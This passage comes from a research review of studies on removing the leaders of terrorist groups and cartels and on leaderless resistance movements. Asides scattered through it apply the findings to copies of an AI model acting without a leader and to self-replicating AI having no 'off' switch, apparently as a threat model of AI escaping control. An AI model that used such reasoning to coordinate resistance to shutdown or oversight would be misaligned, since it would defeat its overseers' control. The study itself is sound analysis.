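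Of the 118 attempts, 46 succeeded. Johnston grouped the attempts by campaign and year, which gave 103 observations, and compared those with a successful attempt to those without one. Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year with a successful attempt (95% interval about 12 to 43), and governments were 32 points more likely to win (95% interval about 18 to 46). Adjusting for region and type of attempt hardly changed either figure. Both effects are large compared with the usual yearly rates, since about 9% of campaigns ended in any given year and governments won about 5%. Since victories rose at least as much as endings did, nearly all the additional endings must have been government victories, not settlements.

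Successful attempts might appear to help only because failed ones make matters worse, for instance by angering the population. To check this, Johnston matched campaign-years that had an attempt with similar ones that had none. Successes still raised the chance of a campaign ending by about 28 percentage points, while failures lowered it by one to three points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

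The design works only if luck determines which attempts succeed. Johnston tested this by comparing the campaigns before successful and failed attempts on six characteristics: how democratic the government was, income per person, population, the size of the armed forces, the elevation of the war zone and its distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. None of the six measures who was winning. Prabhakaran is on the list of successes, and an army that has surrounded its enemy is surely more likely to succeed on its next attempt than one that has not. The estimates may therefore still be too high, though probably less so than in a study that ignores failed attempts.

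### The argument between the three authors

Price argues that Jordan's two-year limit is too short. Few people in counterterrorism expect a single measure to end a group, so a test that counts anything less as a failure is too strict. Price compares it to judging chemotherapy by its effects in the first weeks. Johnston also objects to strict definitions of success, and adds that work in security studies had looked only at cases in which a group lost its leader, which leaves nothing to compare them with. This second criticism seems unfair to Jordan, who did include groups that kept their leaders, even if the comparison had the problems described above.

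Jordan (2012) replied to both articles in *Article Review 15*, written for an academic forum. The review calls them two of the most sophisticated works on the subject but points out that 70% of the decapitated groups in Price's study did not end within two years. If a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused the collapse. This objection is fair against the version of the model in which the damage lasts forever, but weaker against the versions that count only the first one or two years, since those also found an effect.

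Jordan argues, against Johnston, that a government deciding whether to target leaders at all needs a comparison with groups that no one had targeted, rather than with failed attempts. A group whose leader has just escaped is still under attack, and it may have lost other leaders before. The matching exercise partly addresses this problem, but Johnston concedes that it is more speculative than the main result, because it can balance only the characteristics recorded in the data.

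Jordan also notes that the samples differ. Johnston studied guerrilla campaigns, including ones that did not target civilians, while most datasets on terrorism require attacks on civilians. Restricting the study to top leaders may tilt the results toward success, since a top leader may matter more in an insurgency. Most of the data stop in 2003, before the United States greatly expanded its targeting, often against groups that survived. Only five of the 46 successful removals came after 2003.

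In 2019 Jordan published a book based on a much larger dataset. *No Silver Bullets*, in Texas National Security Review, describes the book as covering over 1,000 decapitation events against 180 groups, with case studies of Hamas, al-Qaeda and Peru's Shining Path. The book is mostly about what makes some groups resilient. More events make an estimate more precise, but they don't remove selection bias, because the timing of removals can distort the results however many there are.

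### Police work, politics and other endings

Any estimate of what decapitation does has to compete with the other reasons groups end. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a RAND study, Seth Jones and Martin Libicki emphasize policing and politics: the police and intelligence services break a group up, or its members give up violence and join the political process. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose work Rowlands and Kilberg summarize, lists six endings besides the loss of a leader:

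- The group achieves its aims.
- It negotiates or enters legal politics.
- It fails to pass its cause on to a new generation.
- It loses popular support.
- The state represses it.
- It turns to ordinary crime or to full insurgency.

These explanations overlap with decapitation. Arresting a leader is police work, and usually comes from the same investigation as the arrests of other members. If the group then folds, a study of decapitation will credit the leader's arrest and a study of policing will credit the investigation. A leader's capture can also make a move into politics possible. The two accounts are compatible, but their effects cannot simply be added together.

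Price's model suggests that the state matters independently of decapitation. Groups ended faster in richer countries, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of income per person raised their rate of ending by about 50%. Price treats income as a rough stand-in for the capacity to fight terrorism. A capable state is presumably better both at finding leaders and at everything else that ends a group, so if income measures capacity badly, some of the apparent effect of decapitation is actually an effect of state capacity. Rowlands and Kilberg found no relation between a country's wealth and whether groups ended there, so even the link with income is uncertain.

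Shining Path shows how hard it is to tell whether the loss of a leader caused a group's decline. The Peruvian authorities captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. Johnston says the capture crippled the group's bid for power, and it is probably the most popular example of successful decapitation. Jordan's book attributes the group's decline mainly to weak organization and the loss of local support, according to a review published by NDU Press (2023). Johnston's list includes a second Shining Path leader, whom the government removed in 1999, so the group had replaced Guzmán, but it had not recovered its former strength. Both accounts fit these facts, since a group that was losing supporters would have found it especially hard to replace a leader it depended on.

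Rowlands and Kilberg give the least encouraging results for decapitation. Between 1970 and 2007, 170 of their 249 groups ended. Groups whose leader had fallen in the previous two years were, if anything, slightly less likely to end than the rest. Groups that lost both a leader and a senior commander ended at a higher rate, 8.3% instead of 4.5%, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance. The capture of a senior commander appeared to matter in one type of group, but the whole effect came from one Colombian militia. They looked at whether a group ended in the years just after a loss, so their result is closer to Jordan's than to Price's. Their data included few losses of any kind, so the study could have missed an effect of moderate size.

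### Attacks after the loss of a leader

A group can survive while doing much less, or become more violent before it collapses, so several researchers have counted attacks. Aaron Mannes (2008) compared the number of attacks before and after 60 decapitation strikes, using a sample of 71 groups with more than 100 members each. He found some indication that attacks fell, but Price notes that most of the results were not statistically significant.

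Later studies have had inconsistent results. Rowlands and Kilberg estimated that groups that had lost a leader in the previous two years carried out 62% as many attacks as expected. The estimate was only marginally significant, and earlier losses made no difference. Johnston found fewer attacks and deaths after successful attempts than after failed ones, but only after adjusting for the region and type of attempt. Without those adjustments, neither result was significant, and the estimated effect on attacks was slightly positive. The findings on violence are less robust than those on victory, which stayed about the same in every version of the analysis.

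*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020), the most careful recent study, found that groups carried out more attacks after a strike hit the targeted leader than after a strike missed. It applied Johnston's comparison of hits and misses to American drone strikes in Pakistan. The data come from accounts of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, of which 137 aimed at an individual leader, according to Political Science Now's *drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48% to 70%.

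The assumption about luck is easier to accept here than in Johnston's study, because all the strikes used the same kind of weapon in the same country and the accounts suggest that chance decided which ones hit. But the results come from one campaign and cover only six months. Retaliation, or a loss of control over members who wanted to attack anyway, could raise the number of attacks for a few months even if the group attacked less over the next two years. Another overview, from ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, also reports that targeted killing tends to increase the number of attacks while sometimes lowering their quality.

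Studies also disagree about whether killing a leader works better than arresting one. The effects could differ because an arrested leader can give information or tell followers to stop, while a dead one can become a martyr. Price found that both raised the rate at which groups ended, but could not distinguish their effects. In Johnston's data, killing raised the chance of government victory by about 37 percentage points, and capture by a statistically insignificant 7. But the capture estimate depends on about 16 successful operations, and two of the best-known successes, against Shining Path and the Kurdish PKK, were captures. Rowlands and Kilberg found fewer attacks after a leader's capture and no significant change after a killing.

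Losing a leader likely shortens the life of an average violent group, though probably by less than the headline figures. Price and Johnston used different data and methods, and their main results held up under several alternative assumptions. Much of Jordan's opposing evidence concerns the stricter question of whether a group collapses soon after losing its leader, which it usually does not. It is still quite possible for decapitation to increase violence for months, or to fail completely against a particular group.

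### Groups that the data leave out

All of this evidence is about groups that had a leader whom a government could identify. Price excluded people who acted alone, such as Timothy McVeigh and Ted Kaczynski, because the study was about how organizations work. Groups could enter the data only if they had a name under which someone could record their attacks. That requirement excludes many attacks. In the Global Terrorism Database, which Price, Johnston, and Rowlands and Kilberg all used, 36% of attacks are attributed to "unknown groups". If unconnected cells carried out some of those attacks without claiming them, the cells appear in none of the three samples.

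Price had hoped to test whether decentralized groups withstand decapitation better, but the structure of a secret organization is often impossible to verify. Price could measure only whether a group had one leader or several, and admits that this measure is weak. The number of leaders made no significant difference to how long groups lasted. Two people can jointly run a strict hierarchy, and one person can be the nominal head of a loose collection of cells, so this result is little evidence about decentralization and no evidence about groups without a leader.

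Rowlands and Kilberg sorted groups into four types. The most centralized are bureaucracies such as the Palestine Liberation Organization. A hub-and-spoke group, such as al-Qaeda, has a clear leadership, but local commanders make many of the decisions. The members of an all-channel group, such as the Weather Underground in the United States, are in close contact and have little hierarchy. The loosest type, which they call a market, includes the Earth Liberation Front, an environmental movement with no formal leadership.

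The two looser types were nearly five percentage points more likely to end in any given year, a big difference when the average is 4.5%. Market groups also carried out only 64% as many attacks as the centralized ones. This is some of the best statistical support for the view that groups without a leader are weaker. But the end of a group is hard to define, because a movement like the Earth Liberation Front "ends" when people stop using its name, and the same people might carry on under another.

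The four types are less useful for predicting what happens after a leader is removed. When Rowlands and Kilberg split the data by structure and by how the leader was lost, the results became erratic. Attacks nearly tripled in the year after an all-channel group's leader was killed and fell sharply after a hub-and-spoke group's leader was killed. For market groups, only the rare natural or accidental death of a leader had a significant effect. Since some market groups had leaders who died, even this category is not purely leaderless.

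Researchers without such data disagree about whether decentralization makes groups more resilient. Johnston doubts that it does, since cells that can hardly communicate will struggle to organize anything large. Jordan's qualitative work finds that groups that were already decentralized cope better with losing a leader, though she allows that groups forced to decentralize afterwards may be weaker. *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* (2024), which draws on letters from Osama bin Laden's compound, finds that leaders with loose control over their members struggle to make them adopt precautions against drones. Each of these arguments still involves a leader, however distant. Before bin Laden's death, many observers thought al-Qaeda was a largely leaderless movement, but documents from the compound indicated that he had been closely involved in planning its attacks.

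A group that never had a leader cannot be among the decapitated groups in these studies. If it is included at all, it is counted with the groups that kept their leaders, alongside hierarchies whose commanders the police never caught. The hazard ratios compare groups that lost a leader with this mixed set, so they cannot show whether a leaderless group would last longer than a group that lost its leader or one that kept its leader.

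## Why some groups survive the loss of a leader

Price's hazard ratios are averages over groups that collapsed soon after losing a leader and groups that outlived several. Price argues that decapitation should work when the leader matters to the group's success and is hard to replace. Otherwise, the loss will change little or someone else will soon be doing the same job. Price thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, clandestine and based on values.

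### Why terrorist leaders may be hard to replace

Facing danger together makes members of a violent group unusually cohesive, and very cohesive organizations tend to be less stable when their leader changes. The leader also has no legal authority over anyone. Price argues that getting people to risk their lives without such authority takes charisma, which a successor may lack.

Secrecy makes succession harder because leaders avoid writing down procedures that would help a successor but would also help the police if they found them. Leaders also have a selfish reason not to prepare a deputy, who could become a rival. The Palestinian militant Abu Nidal ordered the murder of 170 followers in one night because he suspected them of treachery. Shining Path's Abimael Guzmán feared a coup and prepared nobody to take over.

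On values, Price borrows the historian James Burns's distinction between transactional leaders, who offer followers something in return for their work, such as a salary, and transformational leaders, who persuade followers to make sacrifices for a cause. A leader who invented the beliefs that hold a group together is harder to replace than one who pays its members, because anyone with enough money can pay them. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo combined Indian and Tibetan Buddhism with Christian ideas of the apocalypse and New Age medicine, and members relied on their leader to explain how these ideas fitted together. After his arrest the group renamed itself Aleph, and it lost more than 90% of its members during the 1990s. But the police also arrested many other members after the group's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, so the loss of the leader can't explain the whole decline.

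A difficult succession can weaken a group for a long time without ending it. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing group in West Germany, had people willing to succeed Andreas Baader after his arrest in 1972. Some may have been better organizers, but they had weaker ideological credentials. None gained the same control, and rivalries between managers and ideologues divided the group. Even so, it did not announce its dissolution until 1998.

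Jordan objects that this theory treats all terrorist groups alike, so it predicts too many collapses and cannot explain why some groups survive. Price never defines charisma. Followers can also learn to obey an office instead of a person, which the sociologist Max Weber called the routinization of charisma. Some terrorist groups pay their members, as a criminal business would, and some keep records despite the risk, as al-Qaeda in Iraq did. Price accepts that losing a leader does less harm once a group has routinized charisma, but does not say which groups will do so.

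### Jordan's theory of resilience

Jordan (2014), in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, attributes a group's ability to survive the loss of its leader to bureaucracy and popular support. A bureaucratic group has administrative staff, a chain of command, and rules that stay the same when people leave. If its leader dies, it has a known way to choose another, and its staff can keep working in the meantime. Popular support brings recruits, money, and help with staying hidden.

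Jordan's 2019 book *Leadership Decapitation* adds ideology to the factors that affect whether a group survives. Religious and separatist beliefs usually come from a community that held them before the group existed, so members do not need a leader to restate them. A small Marxist or white supremacist group is more likely to depend on a doctrine of its own.

Jordan's *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2011) describes the outcomes of the 298 leader removals in *When Heads Roll* by the group's age, size and type. Groups less than ten years old and groups with fewer than 100 members were the most likely to collapse. Decapitation rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members, and never against groups that had been active for over 40 years.

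These figures fit the theory, but the comparison behind them is weak. Even ideological groups, which Jordan considers the most vulnerable type, collapsed about 7% less often if they had lost a leader than if they had not. Losing a leader probably didn't protect them. More likely, again, long-lived groups have more time to lose a leader. Age and size are also only indirect signs of bureaucracy.

Rowlands and Kilberg give the theory mixed support. In their data, older groups were no less likely to end than younger ones, and larger groups were slightly more likely to end. Their results on ideology are closer to Jordan's. In any given year, right-wing groups were about 14 percentage points more likely to end than religious groups, and left-wing groups about 5 points more likely. These figures include endings that had nothing to do with a leader.

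In *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Jordan's book, Megan Stewart points out that the traits that make a terrorist group resilient also make it look more like an insurgent movement. If so, Jordan's results may partly show that large popular movements are harder to destroy than small bands of militants, with or without a leader.

### A replaceable leader and no leader

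A group can fail to meet Price's conditions in two ways. Its members may depend little on the leader, as advocates of leaderless resistance intend. Or the leader may do essential work that someone else can quickly take over, which a bureaucracy makes possible.

The resilient groups Jordan describes survive because they are well organized and can replace their leaders, so their survival is not evidence that a group can do without one. Their example would be relevant to a set of AI copies in which any copy could immediately take over from the one giving orders, but those copies would not be a population without a leader.

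The Islamic State made its leader replaceable. In June 2006 American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, from which the Islamic State grew. Craig Whiteside argues in the reviews by Tankel and colleagues that al-Zarqawi's death helped the group by removing a controversial foreigner. An Iraqi with the habits of a bureaucrat succeeded him, and the group set requirements for its leader, including the right religious background and ties to the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. Whiteside thinks the aim was to attach authority to the position instead of the person.

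When an American raid killed the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in 2019, the group could appoint a successor without revealing his real name. None of its provinces abroad withdrew their allegiance. Members were still pledging loyalty to a leader, though the group may have looked leaderless to outsiders who could not identify him.

Whiteside also found that Jordan's book seriously undercounts attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq. The book counts only five in 2006. Whiteside's own database has 1,104 media statements from the group in that year, and over 90% of the statements for 2006 and 2007 claimed at least one attack. The book's counts therefore cannot show how the group responded to Zarqawi's death.

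### Shining Path, Hamas and al-Qaeda

Price and Jordan would have made opposite predictions about Shining Path after Guzmán's capture in 1992. Guzmán had written its doctrine and prepared no successor, so by Price's reasoning his capture should have been devastating. Jordan's book describes a group with plenty of popular support, an organized chain of command, and an ideology so well established that it no longer depended on Guzmán. By Jordan's reasoning the group should have survived, and it did, though Jordan thinks it was far more vulnerable by the time the authorities arrested Guzmán's successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999.

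Shining Path survived the loss of its leader but became much less violent. In one comparison, Rowlands and Kilberg found that groups of the same type averaged about 53 attacks before losing a leader and about 8 after, and Shining Path accounted for most of that drop. Price's theory better explains the lost strength, and Jordan's explains the survival.

Rowlands and Kilberg class Shining Path as a hub-and-spoke group, while Jordan describes it as bureaucratic. If researchers can classify the same group either way after seeing what happened to it, a case study is a weak test of whether bureaucracy helps groups survive the loss of a leader.

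Hamas fits Jordan's theory more easily. It provided schools and social services, had a formal hierarchy, and was both religious and separatist. Israel killed its leaders Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi in 2004, and two years later Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections. Jordan says that the killings increased support for the group and that its attacks became more frequent over time, though perhaps less deadly. Hamas also drew support from its social services and other sources, so the killings may not explain much of the election result. Jordan's case study covers 1988 to 2014, so it provides no evidence of how Hamas has coped with the much heavier losses of the war that began in October 2023.

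Shortly after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, Jordan predicted that al-Qaeda would probably survive, because it was over twenty years old, religious, probably larger than 500 members, and partly made up of affiliates that ran themselves. The prediction was right. According to ICCT, several of the world's most active and lethal terrorist groups were still affiliated with al-Qaeda in 2024.

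Bin Laden's death may still have done al-Qaeda a lot of harm. Colin Clarke, another reviewer in *Leadership Targeting*, notes that bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, struggled to inspire the same allegiance, and wonders whether bin Laden could have prevented the split that produced the Islamic State. Clarke also notes that middle managers connected al-Qaeda's leaders to its fighters. These managers could keep operations going after a leader's death, but an organization that depends on them can lose them too. Clarke thinks targeted killing worked best against al-Qaeda when the United States removed large parts of its network or people planning attacks abroad, which goes well beyond decapitation.

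### Hezbollah after the killings of 2024

Hezbollah, the Iran-sponsored Lebanese Shi'ite party and armed movement, has faced a harsher test than any of these groups. In September 2024 Israel killed its leader of 32 years, Hassan Nasrallah, and soon afterwards his presumed successor, Hashem Safieddine. In under seven weeks the group also lost at least five other senior commanders, and exploding communication devices put more than 1,500 of its personnel out of action, according to *Between Narrative and Reality* (Burch, 2026).

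There were good reasons to expect Hezbollah to collapse after Nasrallah was killed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Day After Nasrallah* argued that research showing that groups are resilient might not apply to Shi'ite movements, and that Nasrallah's centralized command had led to a succession struggle. Rowlands and Kilberg cite an early paper in which Jordan claimed that groups fell apart every time they lost both their leader and their senior commanders. Killing a successor as well as a leader also disrupts the succession that a bureaucracy is supposed to arrange.

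Hezbollah appointed Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, to lead it about a month after Nasrallah's death. Cohen (2026), in *Whither Hezbollah?*, describes Qassem as a systematic bureaucrat without Nasrallah's personal appeal. Burch says that Hezbollah made up for this by presenting Nasrallah as a martyr and insisting that his authority belonged to the whole organization. Qassem gave televised speeches with Nasrallah's portrait behind him. This is close to Weber's routinization of charisma, though Hezbollah was attempting it in weeks and during a war. In Lebanon's municipal elections of May 2025, Hezbollah and its ally Amal largely kept their Shi'ite voters.

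After American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, Hezbollah attacked Israel again. That was less than two years after Nasrallah's death, so by Jordan's two-year standard the decapitation had failed. But by June, when Cohen was writing, the group was much weaker. It had lost its supply route when the Assad government fell in Syria in December 2024, Iran had cut its funding, and the Lebanese government was demanding that it disarm. Rosenberg's *The Reorganization of Hezbollah Leadership and the Resignation of Wafiq Safa* mentions reports of power struggles between Qassem's pragmatists and a more extreme faction.

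We can't tell how much of this weakness resulted from losing leaders, because Hezbollah would have struggled without Syrian supply routes and Iranian money even with Nasrallah in charge. Its survival is still the strongest of these cases for Jordan's theory, because it lost most of the people a succession normally relies on, yet appointed a new leader and fought another war.

### Drug cartels and the fight to succeed

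Price uses drug cartels as a contrast. They are violent and clandestine, but their members work for profit, so there are always people who want the leader's job. A leaked American customs report of 2010 concluded that removing important cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. The cocaine industry also avoided catastrophic damage when Colombian and American forces killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. But these examples don't show whether a cartel survives losing its leader, because the trade can continue even if the cartel collapses and other suppliers take over its customers.

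Much of the evidence on how removing leaders affects violence comes from Mexico. President Felipe Calderón sent troops against the cartels in December 2006. In March 2009 his government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) covers the removal of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants.

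Governments may catch leaders mostly where violence is already rising, so Calderón and colleagues built a "synthetic" comparison for the places where captures happened. They combined municipalities that had no captures, weighting each so that the combination closely matched the earlier homicide trend in the places with captures. Later differences between the two are then more likely to be effects of the capture.

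Calderón and colleagues used homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as a proxy for drug-related killings. In the six months after a leader's removal, these homicides were about 37% higher than in the comparison, and homicides among everyone else were 34% higher. In neighboring municipalities, killings of young men did not clearly increase, but homicides among the rest of the population were about 30% higher in the second half of the year. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on homicides where it happened, although violence rose in places important for transporting drugs. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study included only 18 leaders.

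Calderón and colleagues suggest four reasons for the increase:

- Members of the cartel fight over who will take charge.
- Rival cartels attack while it is weak.
- Local gangs that no longer answer to anyone turn to kidnapping and extortion.
- The cartel attacks the state.

They had too few cases to test the last of these. The loss of control over local gangs would help explain why violence against the general population lasted longer and spread further than killings of young men.

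*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (2015) also used the timing of captures and found large and sustained effects on homicides. The Mexico Violence Resource Project's research overview, *Kingpin Strategy*, says that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, and that removing mid-ranking members may briefly reduce violence.

The Sinaloa Cartel shows how bad a fight over succession can be. American authorities arrested its co-founder Ismael Zambada in Texas in July 2024, and the cartel's factions went to war on September 9. According to Al Jazeera's *Decapitating cartels?* (2026), homicides in the state of Sinaloa rose from 44 in August to 142 in September. In 2025 there were 1,657, or about 138 a month, so the violence had hardly fallen since the first month of the war. New Lines Institute's *With a Kingpin's Death, Mexico Crosses a Cartel Red Line*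 describes how one faction, the Chapitos, later allied with its historic rival, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. The arrest was probably not the only cause of the war, because RUSI's *The Limits of Decapitation* says the conflict had been building for years.

Price's second condition, that succession is hard, therefore combines two problems: finding someone able and willing to lead, and getting everyone else to accept that person. The Red Army Faction struggled with both. Profit solves the first problem for a cartel but can worsen the second, because several people want the job and can pay gunmen to help them get it. The Islamic State had criteria for choosing a leader, which helped with both. In February 2026 the Mexican military killed Nemesio Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco cartel. RUSI thinks his senior commanders had enough territory, money and weapons to break away, but might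 accept a new leader if they thought it was best for business.

### Whether structure changes the effect

Rowlands and Kilberg provide the most direct statistical test of whether a group's structure affects how it responds to losing a leader. Price's conditions suggest how each of their four types of group should respond. The leader of a bureaucracy matters but should be fairly easy to replace. Decapitation should hurt a hub-and-spoke group most, because its leader coordinates local commanders and there is no strong hierarchy to provide a successor. The other two types should depend less on any leader.

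| Type of group | Does the leader matter? | Is succession hard? | Attacks in the year after a leader's capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | Yes | Less so | No significant change |
| Hub-and-spoke | Yes | Yes | Large fall |
| All-channel | Less so | Unclear | Fall, but not significant |
| Market | Little | Little to replace | No significant change |

One would expect this pattern if Price's conditions were right. Hub-and-spoke groups also carried out fewer attacks on well-defended targets after losing a leader or senior commander, which suggests that the loss reduced their skill as well as their activity.

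The pattern is less convincing alongside the rest of the results. Rowlands and Kilberg looked separately at each combination of four types of group, two ranks of leader, four ways of losing one and two time periods. About three of the 64 possible results would look significant by chance at the usual 5% standard, although there was too little data to estimate some of the 64. A few results make little sense. For example, bureaucracies carried out about 95% fewer attacks in the year after a leader died naturally or by accident, but showed no clear change after a capture, and Rowlands and Kilberg could not explain why.

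Structure also made no clear difference to whether groups ended after losing a leader. Market groups were the only type more likely than usual to end within two years of the loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the loosest groups were the most likely to end, contrary to what supporters of leaderless resistance would expect.

### Whether decapitation makes groups more decentralized

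In 2012 Johnston objected that little evidence supported two common claims: that killing leaders turns hierarchies into loose collections of cells, and that decentralized groups are harder to defeat. There was no better evidence at the time that decentralized groups are easier to defeat. START's *Decentralization in decision making can lead to a decrease in VEO activity* (2012), a University of Maryland review of research on violent extremist organizations, called support for the claim in its title "weak at best".

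Later work gives partial support to the first claim. The Mexico Violence Resource Project reports that most observers think removing leaders has broken up Mexican cartels. But a cartel that splits in two keeps its hierarchy if each part has its own boss, as in Sinaloa. The Islamic State became more structured after Zarqawi's death. Cohen thinks Qassem may have to hand some of Hezbollah's authority to secret councils of local clerics. That would be real decentralization, but it is a forecast.

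Al-Qaeda's survival is the best evidence since 2012 on the second claim. Clarke says that bin Laden's death had little impact on its affiliates in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. According to NDU Press, Jordan's book describes al-Qaeda as a system of loose affiliates, each with its own working bureaucracy and local support. The affiliates could carry on without bin Laden partly because they had commanders and staff. Their survival is evidence that several separate hierarchies are harder to defeat than one, but each hierarchy still has leaders whom a government can try to remove.

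## Leaderless resistance as a doctrine and in practice

The decapitation studies leave out groups that never had a leader, so evidence on such groups has to come from movements that tried to do without one. An American intelligence officer proposed leaderless resistance during the Cold War for use against communist governments. White supremacists later adopted it against their own government, and environmental saboteurs organized in much the same way.

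### A Cold War proposal

Ulius Amoss wanted to help resistance movements in communist Eastern Europe, where the secret police kept destroying them. *Leaderless Resistance* (Mareš, 2020) describes the failures Amoss had in mind. The Polish police uncovered the leader of an underground organization called Freedom and Independence and forced him to work for them. They also arrested parachutists whom the Americans had trained in West Germany, because informers inside exile groups had warned Warsaw about them. Amoss concluded that large secret organizations could no longer stay secret.

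Sources disagree about when Amoss wrote the essay. Mareš dates it to 1953, when Amoss circulated it among American intelligence officials, and says a public reprint appeared on 17 April 1962. Garfinkel places the idea in the early 1960s and connects it to a fear that communists would take over the United States. According to the University of Oregon Libraries' *Ulius L. Amoss papers*, Amoss died in 1961, so the 1962 version was posthumous. Garfinkel's later date probably comes from the reprint.

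Amoss thought the resistance needed "leading ideas" instead of leaders. American intelligence would spread the ideas, people would act on them in small groups, and new leaders would then emerge whom the Americans could support. If the police caught one of these leaders, the movement could produce another. His proposal therefore removed the central source of orders but kept a central source of beliefs in Washington. It also treated the lack of leaders as a stage that a successful movement would outgrow, an idea that later versions mostly dropped.

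The essay had little influence at first. In 1961, anti-Castro exiles with ties to the CIA dropped leaflets over Cuba calling for "phantom cells", but the idea became well known only after American white supremacists adopted it.

### Louis Beam's version

Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan member and Vietnam veteran, published his own "Leaderless Resistance" in a Klan newsletter in 1983 and in his journal *The Seditionist* in 1992. The enemy was now the US federal government. Beam may not have been the first American extremist with the idea. *'Leaderless Resistance'*, a history of the concept in the United States, traces the method to the National Socialist Liberation Front of the early 1970s and its leader Joseph Tommasi, but credits Beam with a comprehensive definition.

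*Leadership vs. Leaderless Resistance* (Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen, 2010) describes how the 1992 version of Beam's essay spread. Beam spoke that October at a meeting of militants in Estes Park, Colorado, and the organizer included the essay in the published proceedings. Beam argued that informers could easily destroy a pyramid-shaped organization, while the government would struggle against a thousand tiny, unconnected cells. He admitted that the method had many disadvantages and called it "a child of necessity".

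Beam's model was the committees of correspondence of the American Revolution, which he described as independent secret cells. This was an odd choice because the committees existed to pass information to one another, the kind of contact Beam wanted cells to minimize. Garfinkel suspects that Beam promoted resistance without leaders to establish himself as a leader. An author can choose a movement's enemies and broad types of target without planning any attack, and may hope that the constitutional right to free speech protects him from prosecution.

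### The assumption of a shared outlook

Beam's cells receive no orders, but he expected their actions to serve the same end because people in a movement know the same philosophy and "generally react to given situations in similar ways". Newspapers, leaflets and computers would keep them informed. Each cell would act when it thought the time was right, or follow others who had acted first.

This assumption combines several others. The members have to hear about the same events, agree on what the events mean, and choose responses that help one another, or at least don't interfere with one another. A shared philosophy makes it likely that they will agree on who the enemy is. It helps much less with timing, or with choosing between two targets that suit the cause equally well, because the best choice depends on what the other cells are about to do. Copies of one AI model might satisfy these assumptions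 better than people do, but people have a mixed record of satisfying them.

Some of Beam's fellow white supremacists never believed in leaderless resistance. Tim Bishop of the Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi group, said fifty people would go fifty different ways and many would end up in prison. William Pierce was the idea's most prominent critic inside the movement. Tom Metzger, who supported it, told Gartenstein-Ross and Gruen that a government crackdown could be the signal for everyone to act. That is reasonable, because an event everybody sees can coordinate people who never communicate, but it leaves the timing to the government. Metzger also relied on the "hundredth monkey", a story in which a habit spreads spontaneously to monkeys on other islands once enough monkeys have learned it. Later research showed that the story was false, and the man who popularized it had to admit this.

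The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols killed 168 people in an attack on a federal building, was a harsh test of the assumption. J. M. Berger, who studies extremism, points out in *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (Defense One, 2019) that McVeigh hoped to inspire a revolution, but the attack produced condemnation and loathing. Plenty of Americans at the time shared McVeigh's hostility to the federal government and saw the same event, but they did not respond as he expected. McVeigh may not have read Beam, so the bombing may not count as a use of the doctrine, but it still shows how badly someone can misjudge what like-minded people will do.

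### Garfinkel's three cases

By 2003 Garfinkel thought leaderless resistance had become the usual strategy of the violent fringe of the animal-rights and environmental movements. Garfinkel's definition is structural and covers any movement that uses cells and has no two-way links of command between the cells and anyone above them.

The paper's three cases range from the most organized to the least. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, or SHAC, was a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tests products on animals. Its public organizers claimed to know nothing about the illegal acts they praised. Garfinkel did not believe that SHAC was leaderless, because somebody had to obtain confidential documents, run its websites and send out the times and places of protests. SHAC also achieved the most of the three. Banks closed Huntingdon's accounts, the last firms willing to trade its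 shares dropped them, and in December 2002 its insurer withdrew after a harassment campaign against the insurer's staff. The pressure worked because many people targeted the same few companies at the same time, which takes organization.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) came closer to the doctrine. It had no membership, and anyone could act in its name by following three published guidelines: damage the finances of those who profit from harming nature, educate the public, and take precautions against hurting people or animals. Garfinkel's last case is a set of Islamist attacks in the United States and abroad by individuals or pairs who did not appear to belong to any organization.

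Garfinkel gives several reasons why mapping a network would not work against such movements. Mapping depends on links between people, and most links in an ordinary terrorist group sustain the organization by moving money, supplies and recruits. People who share only an ideology have no such links. Each of them needs to attack only once, so there may be no pattern to find. Police could try to list everyone who reads a movement's literature online, but the list would include journalists and students, and it would not show why anyone had read the material.

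News coverage partly substitutes for a leader. Journalists report successful attacks and sympathizers copy them, while people forget the failures. When one person attacked a dealership selling large cars, others learned that they could target such dealerships too. People who become more moderate leave, but their earlier writings and deeds stay in circulation and can draw in others years later. Garfinkel says that such a movement has no "off" switch, and some writers now say almost the same about self-replicating AI. Yet Garfinkel also calls leaderless resistance an admission of failure, used by movements that lack broad support and fear informers.

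### The Earth Liberation Front's attacks

*An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the ELF and the related Animal Liberation Front (ALF) in the United States between 1995 and 2010, none of which killed anyone. The two movements chose different targets, as one would expect if each had its own philosophy. About 41% of ELF attacks were on private homes, usually new developments, and 24% were on vehicle dealerships. The ALF attacked no homes, and its most common targets were meat and food plants, universities, and fur or leather companies.

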